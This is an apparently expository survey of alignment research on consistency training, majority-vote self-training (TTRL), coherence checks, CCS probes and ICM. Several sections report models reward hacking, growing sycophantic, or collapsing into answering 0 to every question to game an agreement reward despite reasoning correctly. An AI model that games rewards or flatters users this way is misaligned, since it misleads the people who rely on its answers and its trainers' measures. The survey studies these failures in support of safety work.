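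For example, suppose half of a model's answers score high and half score low, and the fault appears in 60% of the high-scoring answers and 40% of the low-scoring ones. A random answer shows the fault 50% of the time. The best of three answers scores low only if all three do, which has a probability of 1/8, so it shows the fault 7/8 × 60% + 1/8 × 40% = 57.5% of the time. Drawing more answers brings this rate closer to 60% but never above it.

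Selection can therefore change the fault rate only as far as η varies. In most of the tests, η varied by less than ten points between low- and high-scoring answers, too little to explain the largest changes. Selection also doesn't explain why, in tests of three methods on Llama 3.1 8B, drawing one answer, with nothing to select from, reduced reward hacking more than choosing from 16.

Africa and Mani conclude that a shift in the training distribution matters more than which individual answers the program keeps. The generated answers differ as a group from what the model would normally write, so fine-tuning on any selection of them changes its behaviour. For instance, the self-training control generates answers by always taking the most likely next token, and these answers may lack a fault that appears in some random samples. That control reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points, more than three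 of the five methods that generate answers. In another test, replacing some of the training answers with those of a similar-sized Llama model reduced reward hacking further. Using answers from a much larger one made the reduction smaller, so a more capable source did not guarantee a better result.

This evidence counts more strongly against selection than for the alternative explanation. Africa and Mani define the shift as a KL divergence between the generated answers and the model's usual output, but they don't show that larger shifts produce larger changes in behaviour. That explanation also fits sycophancy less well, because self-training left sycophancy almost unchanged while four of the five methods raised it. This suggests that scoring, filtering or revising answers contributed to the increase. The comparison is weak, since only multi-view consistency differed significantly from the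 control, and the control generated its answers with less randomness than most of the other methods.

Consistency training may weaken brittle faults and strengthen stable ones. In support of this view, a comparison of the answers that 8- and 70-billion-weight models gave to the same prompts showed a KL divergence about ten times higher for reward hacking than for sycophancy. The sycophantic answers mostly followed one template of praise and agreement. But a fault that is brittle in one model may not be brittle in another. In the 70-billion-weight models, the five answer-generating methods increased reward hacking in all ten runs, by 23 points on average. These runs used only one random seed, so the reversal needs confirmation.

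### Why the two studies reach different results on sycophancy

Irpan and colleagues found that BCT and ACT reduce sycophancy, but Africa and Mani found that they increase it on average. A perfectly consistent model shows a fault on wrapped prompts as often as the original model did on clean ones. If the original model shows the fault on 60% of wrapped prompts, perfect consistency lowers that rate to 10% when the clean rate is 10%, but raises it to 90% when the clean rate is 90%.

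The studies differed in how reliable their models' answers to clean prompts were. Irpan and colleagues used ordinary models, removed the user's opinion from the clean sycophancy prompts, and kept only the jailbreak examples in which the clean answer was a refusal. They warn that without such precautions the same training could make a model consistently unsafe. Africa and Mani started with models that were already sycophantic about 78% of the time on average, and they say that these models' answers to clean prompts were often sycophantic too.

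That explanation fits the methods that generate new answers. It is less convincing for BCT and ACT, because the clean prompt in their published example is a question about a greatest common divisor with no proposed answer, so the model has nothing to agree with. The loss of general ability may have contributed here, since a model that can no longer work out the answer has no basis for correcting the user.

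The starting model also seems to matter. Two versions of Llama 3.1 8B received the same sycophantic fine-tuning. The five answer-generating methods then raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base version, which had only been trained to predict text. In the version that Meta had already tuned to follow instructions and human preferences, the average change was −0.2 points. Africa and Mani did not report this comparison for BCT and ACT, so it is unclear whether instruction tuning would have prevented their larger increases.

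## Majority voting among a model's own answers

A model can give different answers even to the same prompt, because it draws each token at random. By the stability principle, a sound answer should stay the same under this perturbation. If eight of ten attempts at a problem end at 42, then 42 is more believable than an answer that appeared once.

Majority voting uses agreement among a model's own answers as a proxy for correctness. It is useful at inference and works for a while as a training reward, but with long training, agreement can stop indicating correctness.

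### Self-consistency decoding

Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced this procedure in 2022 under the name self-consistency. It samples several chains of reasoning from the model for the same question and returns the most common final answer. Two chains that reach 42 by different methods count as two votes for 42. The vote resembles the one over noisy copies of an image, except that the randomness comes from the model's sampling.

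Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives five independent ones, each right with probability 0.6. The vote is right if at least three of the five are right, which has probability

10(0.6)³(0.4)² + 5(0.6)⁴(0.4) + (0.6)⁵ = 0.68.

If a question has two possible answers and the model's samples are independent, a majority vote over five samples is right 68% of the time for a model that is 60% accurate, and 32% of the time for one that is 40% accurate. With 65 samples, these figures become about 95% and 5%. Voting therefore strengthens whichever answer the model already favours. When there are many possible answers, the right one doesn't need an absolute majority. If it appears 40% of the time and six wrong answers appear 10% of the time each, a vote over many samples will almost always be right.

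This calculation assumes the same 60% chance on every question. In practice a model is reliable on some questions and consistently wrong on others, so its answers to one question tend to be right or wrong together. The table shows how these correlated errors affect a vote of five when average accuracy is 60%.

| Accuracy of single answers | Average for one answer | Average for a vote of five |
|---|---|---|
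| 60% on every question | 60% | 68% |
| 90% on half the questions, 30% on the other half | 60% | 58% |
| 100% on three-fifths of the questions, 0% on the rest | 60% | 60% |

With the 90/30 split, voting raises accuracy by 9 points on the easy half but lowers it by 14 on the hard half. In the last row, all five answers are always the same, whether right or wrong, so their agreement is no evidence that they are correct.

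*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao et al., 2025) tested majority voting over four sampled answers on three small models. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, voting raised accuracy by only 0.4 to 1.4 points over the better of two single-answer prompts.

### Turning the vote into a reward

In 2025, two groups used the vote to train models without known answers. Zuo and colleagues called their method TTRL, for test-time reinforcement learning, because it trains on the test questions themselves while their answers stay hidden. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used almost the same reward, mainly on separate training questions. Training works as follows:

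1. The current model writes a group of answers to a question (32 in most of Shafayat and colleagues' experiments).
2. The program finds the commonest final answer.
3. Each answer that matches it earns a reward of 1, and every other answer earns 0.
4. A reinforcement learning method such as GRPO makes the rewarded answers more likely.
5. The updated model votes on the next questions.

Training makes the most common answer more likely, whether or not it is right. Once all 32 answers agree, every reward equals the group's average, so the question produces no further update.

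*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports that TTRL raised the 64-sample majority accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%. After training, the model's single answers were more accurate on average than its original 64-sample vote. This is surprising because a model that had only learned to repeat its old majority answers would have scored only 66.4%.

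Shafayat and colleagues trained the same model on three collections of mathematics problems and tested it on other competitions. Its peak accuracy was roughly double the base model's. With two of the collections, this matched the peak from training on the true answers. With DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 problems, the model reached about 75% of the final performance it achieved with true answers.

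### Collapse in longer training

On DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then fell sharply, while training on true answers continued to produce gradual gains. When accuracy fell, the agreement reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped. The KL penalty's weight of 0.001 was too low to prevent this. The collapsed model wrote essentially random tokens, followed by nearly the same final answer to every question. Training on the easier MATH problems led to a similar collapse after more than two passes through the data.

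Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, show more clearly how a collapsed model behaves. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with the majority-vote reward, and it improved at first, then collapsed at around 500 steps. At step 846, when asked how to prepare a sugar solution of a given strength, the model correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 g of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. For a question about a wheel slowed by friction, it derived the correct top speed, τ₀/k, and again answered 0. All the sampled answers to each question were 0, so each earned the full reward.

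The voting reward depends only on whether the model's final answers match. The model could still work out its answers, but it could also get the full reward by answering 0 every time.

Some models are more prone to collapse than others. In tests by Rahman and colleagues, only the mathematics-specialised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B kept its gains under the voting reward. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics while its reward rose. A related reward, based on how confidently the model predicts each token, led to collapse in every setting they tried.

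The number of questions may also matter. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on the 30 questions of the AIME 2024 competition, accuracy levelled off but did not collapse. They suggest that the model's answers to each of so few questions soon all agree, which ends the updates. With a large stream of new questions, training keeps rewarding any behaviour that produces agreement on all of them.

### A proof for one question

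Zhang and colleagues prove that the reward drives the model's likeliest answer to certainty. Call that answer y* and assume it wins every vote. It then earns 1 and all others earn 0, so a small training step with learning rate η changes log π(y*) by about

η · π(y*) · ‖∇ log π(y*)‖².

This is never negative, so the log-probability keeps rising. It cannot pass 0, the logarithm of 1, so it must converge.

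These facts alone do not establish the published proof's conclusion that it converges to 0, because a rising quantity can level off below its upper bound. The conclusion does hold in the proof's simplified setting, where every possible answer has its own adjustable score and the KL penalty is negligible. The gradient there vanishes only when y* has all the probability, so the quantity can't level off earlier.

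If y* is wrong, training makes the model certain of a wrong answer. In the example with 90% accuracy on half the questions and 30% on the other half, the model would end up always right on the first half and always wrong on the second. Its average accuracy would fall from 60% to 50%.

The proof covers only one question at a time, so it doesn't explain why a model would give the same answer to every question, or how TTRL could make single answers better than the original vote. Both can happen only if training on some questions changes the answers to others.

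### Why wrong votes can cancel

Wilson and colleagues study this effect directly. All questions share the model's weights, and the program adds up the gradients from a whole batch of questions before it changes them. Let G_true be the total update with true answers as labels, and G_vote the update with majority votes. They split the latter into two parts:

G_vote = (1 − β) · G_true + E, with E at right angles to G_true.

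The shrinkage β is the share of the true-label update that is lost under voting. It acts much like a lower learning rate, so it slows training without changing its direction. The misdirection is the length of E divided by the length of G_true. It measures how much voting moves the weights in a direction that training on true labels would not.

Wrong votes on different questions may produce gradients in unrelated directions. These partly cancel, so the sum of n such gradients of equal size grows only with √n. The gradients from true labels share a small component, which grows in proportion to n when they are summed. In a large enough batch, this shared component outweighs the sum of the wrong gradients, however often the votes are wrong.

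The table applies Wilson and colleagues' formula to an example in which 30% of questions have a wrong vote, a wrong vote's error is as large as a typical true-label gradient, and the average cosine between the true-label gradients of two questions is 0.02. The cosine is 1 for two gradients in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. In the last column, the errors are as closely aligned with each other as the true-label gradients are.

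| Questions per batch | Misdirection, unrelated errors | Misdirection, aligned errors |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 4,096 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

Larger batches remove the misdirection from unrelated errors, but in the aligned case it never falls below 0.30.

On Qwen3-4B-Base, the errors from wrong votes were hardly aligned. Before training, their average cosine similarity was between 0.0002 and 0.0004, about the same as for purely random rewards. For the true-label gradients, it was 0.007 to 0.022.

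A wrong vote also has little influence on the model's answers to its own question. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in those answers. In the first training batch, 76 of the 256 questions had a wrong majority answer. By a first-order estimate, the update still made right answers more likely on 82% of those 76, because the rest of the batch outweighed the wrong label. This explains how training on votes can correct some of them.

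### Tests on five models

Even two updates from true labels differ if they come from different questions, so Wilson and colleagues split the questions in half and compared updates across the halves. They then corrected for the noise of sampling questions to estimate the cosine between the average majority-vote update and the average true-label update.

| Model | True labels against true labels | Votes against true labels | Corrected cosine |
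|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 |

An estimated cosine can exceed the true maximum of 1. All five 95% confidence intervals include 1, so these data show no detectable difference between the direction of the vote updates and the true-label direction.

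However, the comparison uses only questions on which the model gave both right and wrong answers (164 of 256 for Qwen3-4B-Base). When every sampled answer is wrong, true labels produce no update, but majority voting still rewards the most common wrong answer unless all the answers are identical. The table therefore does not show whether errors from questions with only wrong answers also cancel.

Another test deliberately changed the true labels. Flipping each reward r with probability q changes its average to q + (1 − 2q)r. Subtracting the group average removes the constant q, which leaves the true update multiplied by 1 − 2q. Random flips of 30% should therefore shorten the average update to 40% of its length without changing its direction.

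For comparison, Wilson and colleagues flipped about the same share of labels by a shared rule, marking the longest right answers as wrong and the shortest wrong answers as right. The table gives the corrected cosine with the true-label update on Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

| Share of labels flipped | At random | By the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

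The structure of label errors matters much more than their number. Flipping labels at random preserved the update's direction, although the result at 30% was too noisy for a confidence interval. When the length rule flipped 30% of the labels, the update pointed slightly away from the true-label direction.

Majority voting mislabelled only 7.5% of the answers in this test, so the results for higher error rates come from artificial errors. Rahman and colleagues tested more natural errors by replacing true labels with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models kept improving on mathematics and science with up to 70% of questions mislabelled, but Llama models got worse once 50% were mislabelled. Cancellation may therefore depend on the model as well as on the batch.

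### Cancellation and collapse

These findings are compatible with collapse, because the habit of answering 0 is a shared error. If a model begins to answer 0 on a few unrelated questions and 0 wins each vote, all those votes reward the same change in the weights, much like labels flipped by the length rule. A larger batch only adds more such votes. The batch-level account implies that training will go wrong once such a shortcut spreads, but it doesn't predict when.

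Wilson and colleagues followed training for only 20 steps, whereas Shafayat and colleagues' accuracy on DAPO peaked after 400 or more. The number of questions differed less. Wilson and colleagues used 256 per step, or about 5,100 in total, while Shafayat and colleagues used 16 per step, or 6,400 to 9,600 by the peak.

Even the short runs showed some warning signs. The gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy grew from 9 to 15 points when the model was trained on votes, but stayed at 9 to 10 points when it was trained on true labels. Errors from different training steps also pointed slightly in the same direction (an average cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for random rewards), so they built up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. The randomness of the model's outputs rose sharply after step 15, and Wilson and colleagues analysed only the early stage of training.

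Training on true labels also improved accuracy more than training on votes. After 20 steps, the 64-sample majority accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with true labels. The difference was much smaller for single answers, whose accuracy rose by 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 points with true labels. Training on votes had mainly taught the model to give on its first attempt the answer that would have won its original vote.

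Training also corrected some votes. Before training, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems. After training on votes for other problems, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as repeated sampling alone would explain. Among the hardest problems where the majority answer had been right, it became wrong on 4.4%.

Doubling the batch to 512 questions did not close the gap with true labels, so misdirection within each step is probably not the main cause. Wilson and colleagues do not determine the cause. Their training results come from one model with two runs per reward, and at step 10 the advantage of true labels was smaller than the variation between runs.

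### Early stopping and easier questions

Shafayat and colleagues tested three ways to avoid collapse. The simplest was to set aside 1% of the DAPO problems, about 174 with known answers, and stop training when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so this kept almost all of the gain. The method needs few known answers, but the model stops improving once training ends.

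They also trained on only the easiest third of DAPO. One way to choose these problems is to keep those on which the base model's votes agree most, which requires no known answers. This filter discards the uncertain votes, which are most likely to be wrong, but it can't remove mistakes that the model makes confidently. The model improved through three passes without collapsing, and its accuracy was comparable to training on all of DAPO with true answers.

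The third approach takes all the votes from the original model before training starts and never updates them, so the labels cannot shift toward 0 even if the model answers 0 more and more often. Training stayed stable and reached about the same accuracy as with fresh votes.

Wilson and colleagues found that fixed votes, which come from the original model, were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but produced much less of the update that true labels would give. The two findings can both hold if fixed votes make training slower but safer. They still lead to opposite advice, because Wilson and colleagues recommend labelling with the current model to keep its errors unrelated.

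### Better votes and rewards for variety

Other safeguards try to improve the vote itself. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that agreement rose much faster under voting than under true labels, while accuracy soon stopped improving. Their method, DistriTTRL, uses the model's confidence to split its answers into high- and low-confidence groups. It removes the low-confidence group's most common answer from the high-confidence group, then holds the vote among the remaining answers. As written, this rule discards the right answer whenever it is the most common one in the low-confidence group, even if most of the high-confidence answers agree with it.

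DistriTTRL also gives less weight to questions on which the model produces very few different answers. With Qwen2.5-7B, it averaged 53.8% accuracy on three mathematics tests, compared with 51.6% for TTRL and 33.2% for the base model. Training on the test questions with their true answers as labels gave 78.7%, which is an upper limit rather than a fair comparison because the model was tested on the same questions.

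Zhang and colleagues replace the vote with a reward called CoVo, which scores the reasoning as well as the final answer using two measures, consistency and volatility. Consistency is the share of a solution's steps at which the model already assigns the solution's final answer a higher probability than the rival answers from other samples. Volatility is how far into the solution a rival last had a higher probability. On MMLU questions, consistency averaged 0.82 for correct solutions and 0.24 for incorrect ones. A solution that reasons towards 68.4 but answers 0 should therefore receive little reward, at least while the model's probabilities still follow its reasoning.

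CoVo outscored TTRL by only 0.3 to 0.6 points on each of three models, averaged over seven tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning. Those runs made a single pass through the training data, so they give limited evidence about long training.

Voting can also eliminate a correct answer that only a minority of samples reach. Each update makes that answer rarer, and once the model no longer produces it, later votes cannot choose it. CoVo includes a bonus for less predictable reasoning steps, which is meant to keep the model producing alternatives. Removing the bonus lowered average accuracy by 0.4 points on Llama-3.2-3B and 1.1 points on Qwen2.5-3B. Most of the 1.1-point drop comes from one small test, where the difference was equivalent to two questions.

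This loss of right answers was not visible early in training. Wilson and colleagues drew 64 answers to each of the hardest MATH-500 problems from models trained for ten steps. At least one answer was right on 86.2% of the problems after training on votes and on 85.5% after training on true labels.

The table compares the safeguards by their measured effects. The experiments used different models and tests, so the figures do not form a ranking.

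| Safeguard | Known answers needed | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | About 174 | Keeps nearly all of the peak gain |
| Easiest third, chosen by agreement | None | No collapse in three passes, accuracy comparable to training with true answers |
| Fixed votes from the original model | None | Stable, accuracy similar to fresh votes |
| DistriTTRL | None | 2.3 points above TTRL |
| CoVo | None | 0.3 to 0.6 points above TTRL |

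Stopping training early, choosing easier questions and keeping the votes fixed each prevented the collapse seen with ordinary voting on DAPO. The more elaborate rewards improved accuracy only slightly.

Preparing the model before reinforcement learning can also help. Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on worked reasoning for 43,500 mathematics problems, and training it on its own votes then improved its scores. The gains were larger when the model had first trained on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. When they fine-tuned it on the same problems with only the final solutions, training on votes did not improve its scores. They attribute the difference to whether the model's reasoning supports its final answer, since a model that reaches answers by other means can raise its reward without reasoning better.

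## Logical and probabilistic coherence as a signal of truth

Majority voting compares a model's repeated answers to one question. Answers to different questions can also conflict, for example if a model labels both "the bridge is open" and "the bridge is closed" as true. Coherence rules out such contradictions. A program can check for them without being given any correct answers, which makes coherence attractive for questions that people cannot judge reliably.

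Removing a contradiction provably improves accuracy, but often only slightly. The larger gains depend on what the model learned in pretraining, and methods that search for coherence sometimes find a concept other than truth.

### What coherence guarantees for a forecast

Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain. A forecaster who bets at these odds will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry. Together the tickets cost $1.20, but exactly one of them pays, so the forecaster loses 20 cents whatever the weather. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

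Moving both probabilities to 0.5 removes the sure loss and also improves accuracy, measured by the squared difference between each probability and its outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Whatever the weather, the original pair has a total squared error of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, while the new pair has 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50.

The improvement follows from Pythagoras's theorem. If p and q are the two probabilities, the coherent pairs form the line p + q = 1, and both possible outcomes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), lie on it. Projecting a pair onto the line moves it at a right angle to the line, so its squared distance from either outcome falls by the square of the distance it moved, which is (p + q − 1)²/2, or 0.02 here.

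The guarantee covers only the total error of the two forecasts. If it rains, the error of the rain forecast rises from 0.16 to 0.25. The guarantee also depends on moving to the nearest coherent pair. Probabilities of 0.9 for rain and 0.1 for no rain are just as coherent as 0.5 and 0.5, but their total error is 1.62 if it stays dry, so a coherent forecaster can be much less accurate than an incoherent one.

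### Arbitrage checks on language models

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) turns the sure loss into a score for ten kinds of logical relation. The simplest are negation and paraphrase. Another is that the probability of P multiplied by the probability of Q given P should equal the probability that both happen.

To compute the score, they treat each forecast as a price in a market. A trader who moves the price of an event from f to p gains log(p/f) if the event happens and log((1 − p)/(1 − f)) if it doesn't. The violation is the largest profit a trader can guarantee. For an event and its negation with probabilities p and q, it is

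−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

In the rain example, the trader moves both prices to 0.5. This loses 0.182 on the event that happens and gains 0.223 on the other, for a sure profit of 0.041. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 give a profit of about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold for a failed check. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of one by 0.1, but they give a profit of 0.057 because the score is more sensitive near 0 and 1.

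Eight language models were tested with various prompts on questions from forecasting websites and questions generated from news articles. The negation check tests whether the probabilities a model gives to a statement and its negation add up to 1. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed this check on more than half of the pairs in each set.

Less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. For the conditional-probability check, the correlation between violations and squared error was 0.92 on the website questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For the negation check, it was 0.60 and −0.36. For all ten checks combined, it was 0.62 and 0.49, only a little higher than the correlation between a model's error rate on the MMLU exam and its squared error in forecasting (0.55 and 0.38). Much of the link may therefore reflect general ability, since better models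 are more consistent and better at forecasting.

A better test of whether coherence itself helps is to enforce it. Paleka and colleagues built an inference procedure called ArbitrageForecaster, which works as follows:

1. Generate questions that are logically related to the original one.
2. Ask the base model for a probability for each.
3. Find the consistent probabilities that give the trader the largest guaranteed profit.
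4. Return the new probability for the original question.

The result can still be inconsistent. If the base model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to its paraphrase and 0.7 to a paraphrase of that paraphrase, the procedure returns about 0.55 for the first and 0.65 for the second. Applying the procedure to its own output brings these values closer together.

With GPT-4o-mini as the base model, ArbitrageForecaster became more consistent on the checks it enforced, especially negation, but its consistency on other checks and its accuracy did not reliably improve. The rain example suggests one reason accuracy may not improve much. Correcting two probabilities that add up to 1.2 improves the score by an average of only 0.01 per forecast, and the forecast for the original question may get better or worse. A forecaster can also pass the negation and paraphrase checks by answering 50% to everything. Paleka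 and colleagues expect that passing many different checks would be hard without a consistent picture of the world, but they warn that a model trained on these scores could learn to improve them without forecasting better.

### Contrast-consistent search

A model's written answers may repeat common mistakes even when its activations contain information about the truth. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search, or CCS, to find that information without labels. It works as follows:

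1. Write each question in two versions, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No".
2. Run the model on both and record its activations at the last token of one layer.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". This removes most of the difference that comes from the final word alone.
4. Train a probe, a simple formula that converts the activations φ into a probability σ(θ·φ + b), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

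Here θ is a direction in the space of activations and b is an offset. If the probe gives p⁺ to the "Yes" version and p⁻ to the "No" version, the loss for that pair is

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term measures incoherence. The second measures lack of confidence, because it is small only when one of the two probabilities is close to zero.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Incoherence | Lack of confidence | Loss |
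|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The second term penalises the trivial solution of assigning 0.5 to everything, which is perfectly coherent. But the first and last rows have the same loss, so training cannot determine which end of the direction means "true". Researchers usually choose the end that gives the higher accuracy on labelled examples, which makes the method look slightly better than it is.

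### Why other features satisfy the same loss

Burns and colleagues found that CCS outperformed ordinary prompting across ten collections of language tasks. A year later, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can minimize the loss without detecting truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the word "river", both terms of the loss are zero on every question if a probe gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the property holds and the reverse when it doesn't. Such a probe detects only the property, not which answer is true.

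Farquhar and colleagues also found in practice that CCS can pick out features other than truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how CCS could easily pick out a character's opinion in the prompt, or the presence of irrelevant extra tokens, instead of correctness. The problem is narrower than the proof suggests, because the proof allows any function, whereas a real probe uses a single direction in the activations. CCS can therefore find only features that the model already represents in roughly that form, and truth may be one of the few that are prominent.

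Researchers have proposed several ways to help CCS find truth rather than an irrelevant feature. Walter Laurito and colleagues suggested sorting the activations into clusters and normalising each cluster separately, so that a prominent irrelevant feature has less effect. Canavan and colleagues tried this in limited experiments and did not think it changed their conclusions about the difficulty of the problem. They also tested combining many different probes, in the hope that at least some of them track truth, and adding a supervised loss on easy questions with known answers, such as which of two numbers is larger.

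Their tests used statements that a method could classify either by truth or by another feature. In LIAR, a collection of political claims, each claim has a label for factual correctness and an unrelated label for political leaning. When the prompt was about correctness, almost every method's answers still matched the political labels better than the correctness labels. The exceptions were methods that combined many probes, each based on one of the main directions in which the activations vary. No method performed reliably across all the tests, so combining probes is at best a partial solution.

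CCS also did significantly worse when every mathematical solution in its training set was correct than when half were. Such imbalance matters for tasks like finding malicious code, where nearly all available examples are harmless and nobody knows which are malicious.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, respond to the same problem by asking for more than logical consistency. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization or ICM, looks for a set of labels in which a pretrained model can predict each label from all the others. They call this property mutual predictability. For examples x₁, …, x_N with labels y₁, …, y_N, it is

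M = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other examples and their labels).

The model computes these probabilities by reading the other labelled examples in its prompt. ICM then maximises

U = αM − I,

where I counts contradictions and α sets how much mutual predictability matters. The contradictions are simple ones. For instance, two different final answers to the same mathematics problem cannot both be right, and answer A cannot be better than B while B is better than A.

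An example from Wen and colleagues shows what each part does. A model must judge four claims:

- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
- Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

There are 16 ways to label the four claims true or false, but only four of them make exactly one claim in each pair true, as logic requires. One of these favours honesty and hacking tests, and another favours lying and correct code. Neither fits a single concept that the model has learned. The third favours honesty and correct code, and the fourth favours lying and hacking tests. These two are mirror images, like the first and last rows of the CCS table, but the model gives the third a higher probability because it already associates the word "harmless" with honesty. This lets ICM choose between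 true and false, which the CCS loss cannot do.

### The search for labels

With 2,560 examples, there are 2²⁵⁶⁰ possible sets of true-or-false labels, so ICM uses an approximate search:

1. Label a few examples at random, usually eight, and resolve any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, or one that already has a label. The search favours unlabelled examples that are logically related to labelled ones.
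3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others.
4. If the new label contradicts an existing one, try every consistent pair of labels for the two examples and use the pair with the highest U.
5. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls by d, keep the change with probability e^(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that decreases during the search.

Accepting some worse labellings early helps the search escape a poor start. At the initial temperature of 10, a change that lowers U by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted. After about 9,000 steps, the temperature is 1 and the chance is 0.7%. The search usually takes two to four steps per example. Engineers can then use the labels as examples in a prompt or as data to fine-tune the model.

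When Wen and colleagues started the search from eight wrong labels, accuracy on one test fell only moderately, because later steps could correct early mistakes. Removing the count of contradictions also did little harm on that test. On pairs of chatbot answers, however, the search without the count almost always gave every example the same label, a trivial solution that makes each label easy to predict from the rest.

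### How ICM compares with human labels

The table shows the accuracy of Llama models on new examples after fine-tuning on different labels, with CCS probes for comparison. GSM8K contains school math problems with proposed solutions, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. Alpaca contains pairs of chatbot answers, which the model must compare for helpfulness and harmlessness. The reference labels are the benchmarks' correct labels, except in Alpaca, where each label comes from one person.

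| Task | Reference labels | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Author's gender | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% | not tested |

The ICM results were so close to those from training on correct labels that Wen and colleagues suspected a label leak. They removed the labels from the data file and reran the method, and one team member reproduced the findings with separate code.

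Wen and colleagues included the last task, identifying which of two blog posts a man wrote, because models are much better at it than people. Five people averaged about 60% accuracy, so their labels would have been unreliable. ICM matched training on the correct labels. This result is the strongest evidence that coherence can bring out abilities that human labels would miss.

A larger experiment used Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025. The researchers used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of answers, trained a reward model on those labels, and used it to train a chat assistant with reinforcement learning. On average, this assistant scored about as well as one trained from Anthropic's production-grade human labels, though it scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. The scores came from another Anthropic reward model, so they don't directly show which assistant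 people would prefer. On a standard test of reward models, the one trained on human labels did better on average than the one trained on ICM labels.

ICM's labels work better as examples in a prompt than equally accurate labels with random mistakes. Wen and colleagues showed this by taking correct labels and flipping some at random until they were exactly as accurate as ICM's. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) found the same pattern on opinion surveys. ICM's labels led to 71.7% accuracy in predicting answers to one international survey, compared with 71.2% for the real survey labels. Random mistakes probably do more harm because they obscure the concept the examples should demonstrate, whereas coherent labels still point to one concept. If that concept is wrong, though, coherent mistakes would be more dangerous than random ones.

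### When ICM finds another concept

Wen and colleagues designed one task that ICM could not solve. Of two poems, the one that mentioned the sun always counted as better, but the instructions were only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem does not favour the sun. Coherence gave no information about this preference, which a few labelled examples could have revealed.

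In the opinion surveys, the limit is more natural, because a set of answers can form a coherent picture of a country without matching what its people believe. ICM greatly improved predictions of how people in Turkey and Jordan answered, but it brought no significant gain for Nigeria or Russia, and accuracy fell for Brazil.

Canavan and colleagues also tested a simpler relative of ICM, in which the model repeatedly labels the examples, with each round's labels included in the next round's prompt. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues had compared methods of this kind with ICM to find out which parts of ICM matter, and found similar label accuracy with much less compute. Canavan and colleagues therefore used the simpler method as a stand-in for ICM, so their results are indirect evidence about ICM itself.

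When the prompt asked whether the political claims were true, the stand-in also followed political leaning. It did better on a collection of news comments. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, most methods responded at least as much to its toxicity, but the stand-in did not.

In another test, the prompt included a character who agreed with a randomly chosen one of two solutions to a math problem. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Changing the tense of a solution instead changed most methods' accuracy by less than two points. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the methods assign labels based on whichever feature is most prominent to the model, and that a person's opinion is more prominent than grammar.

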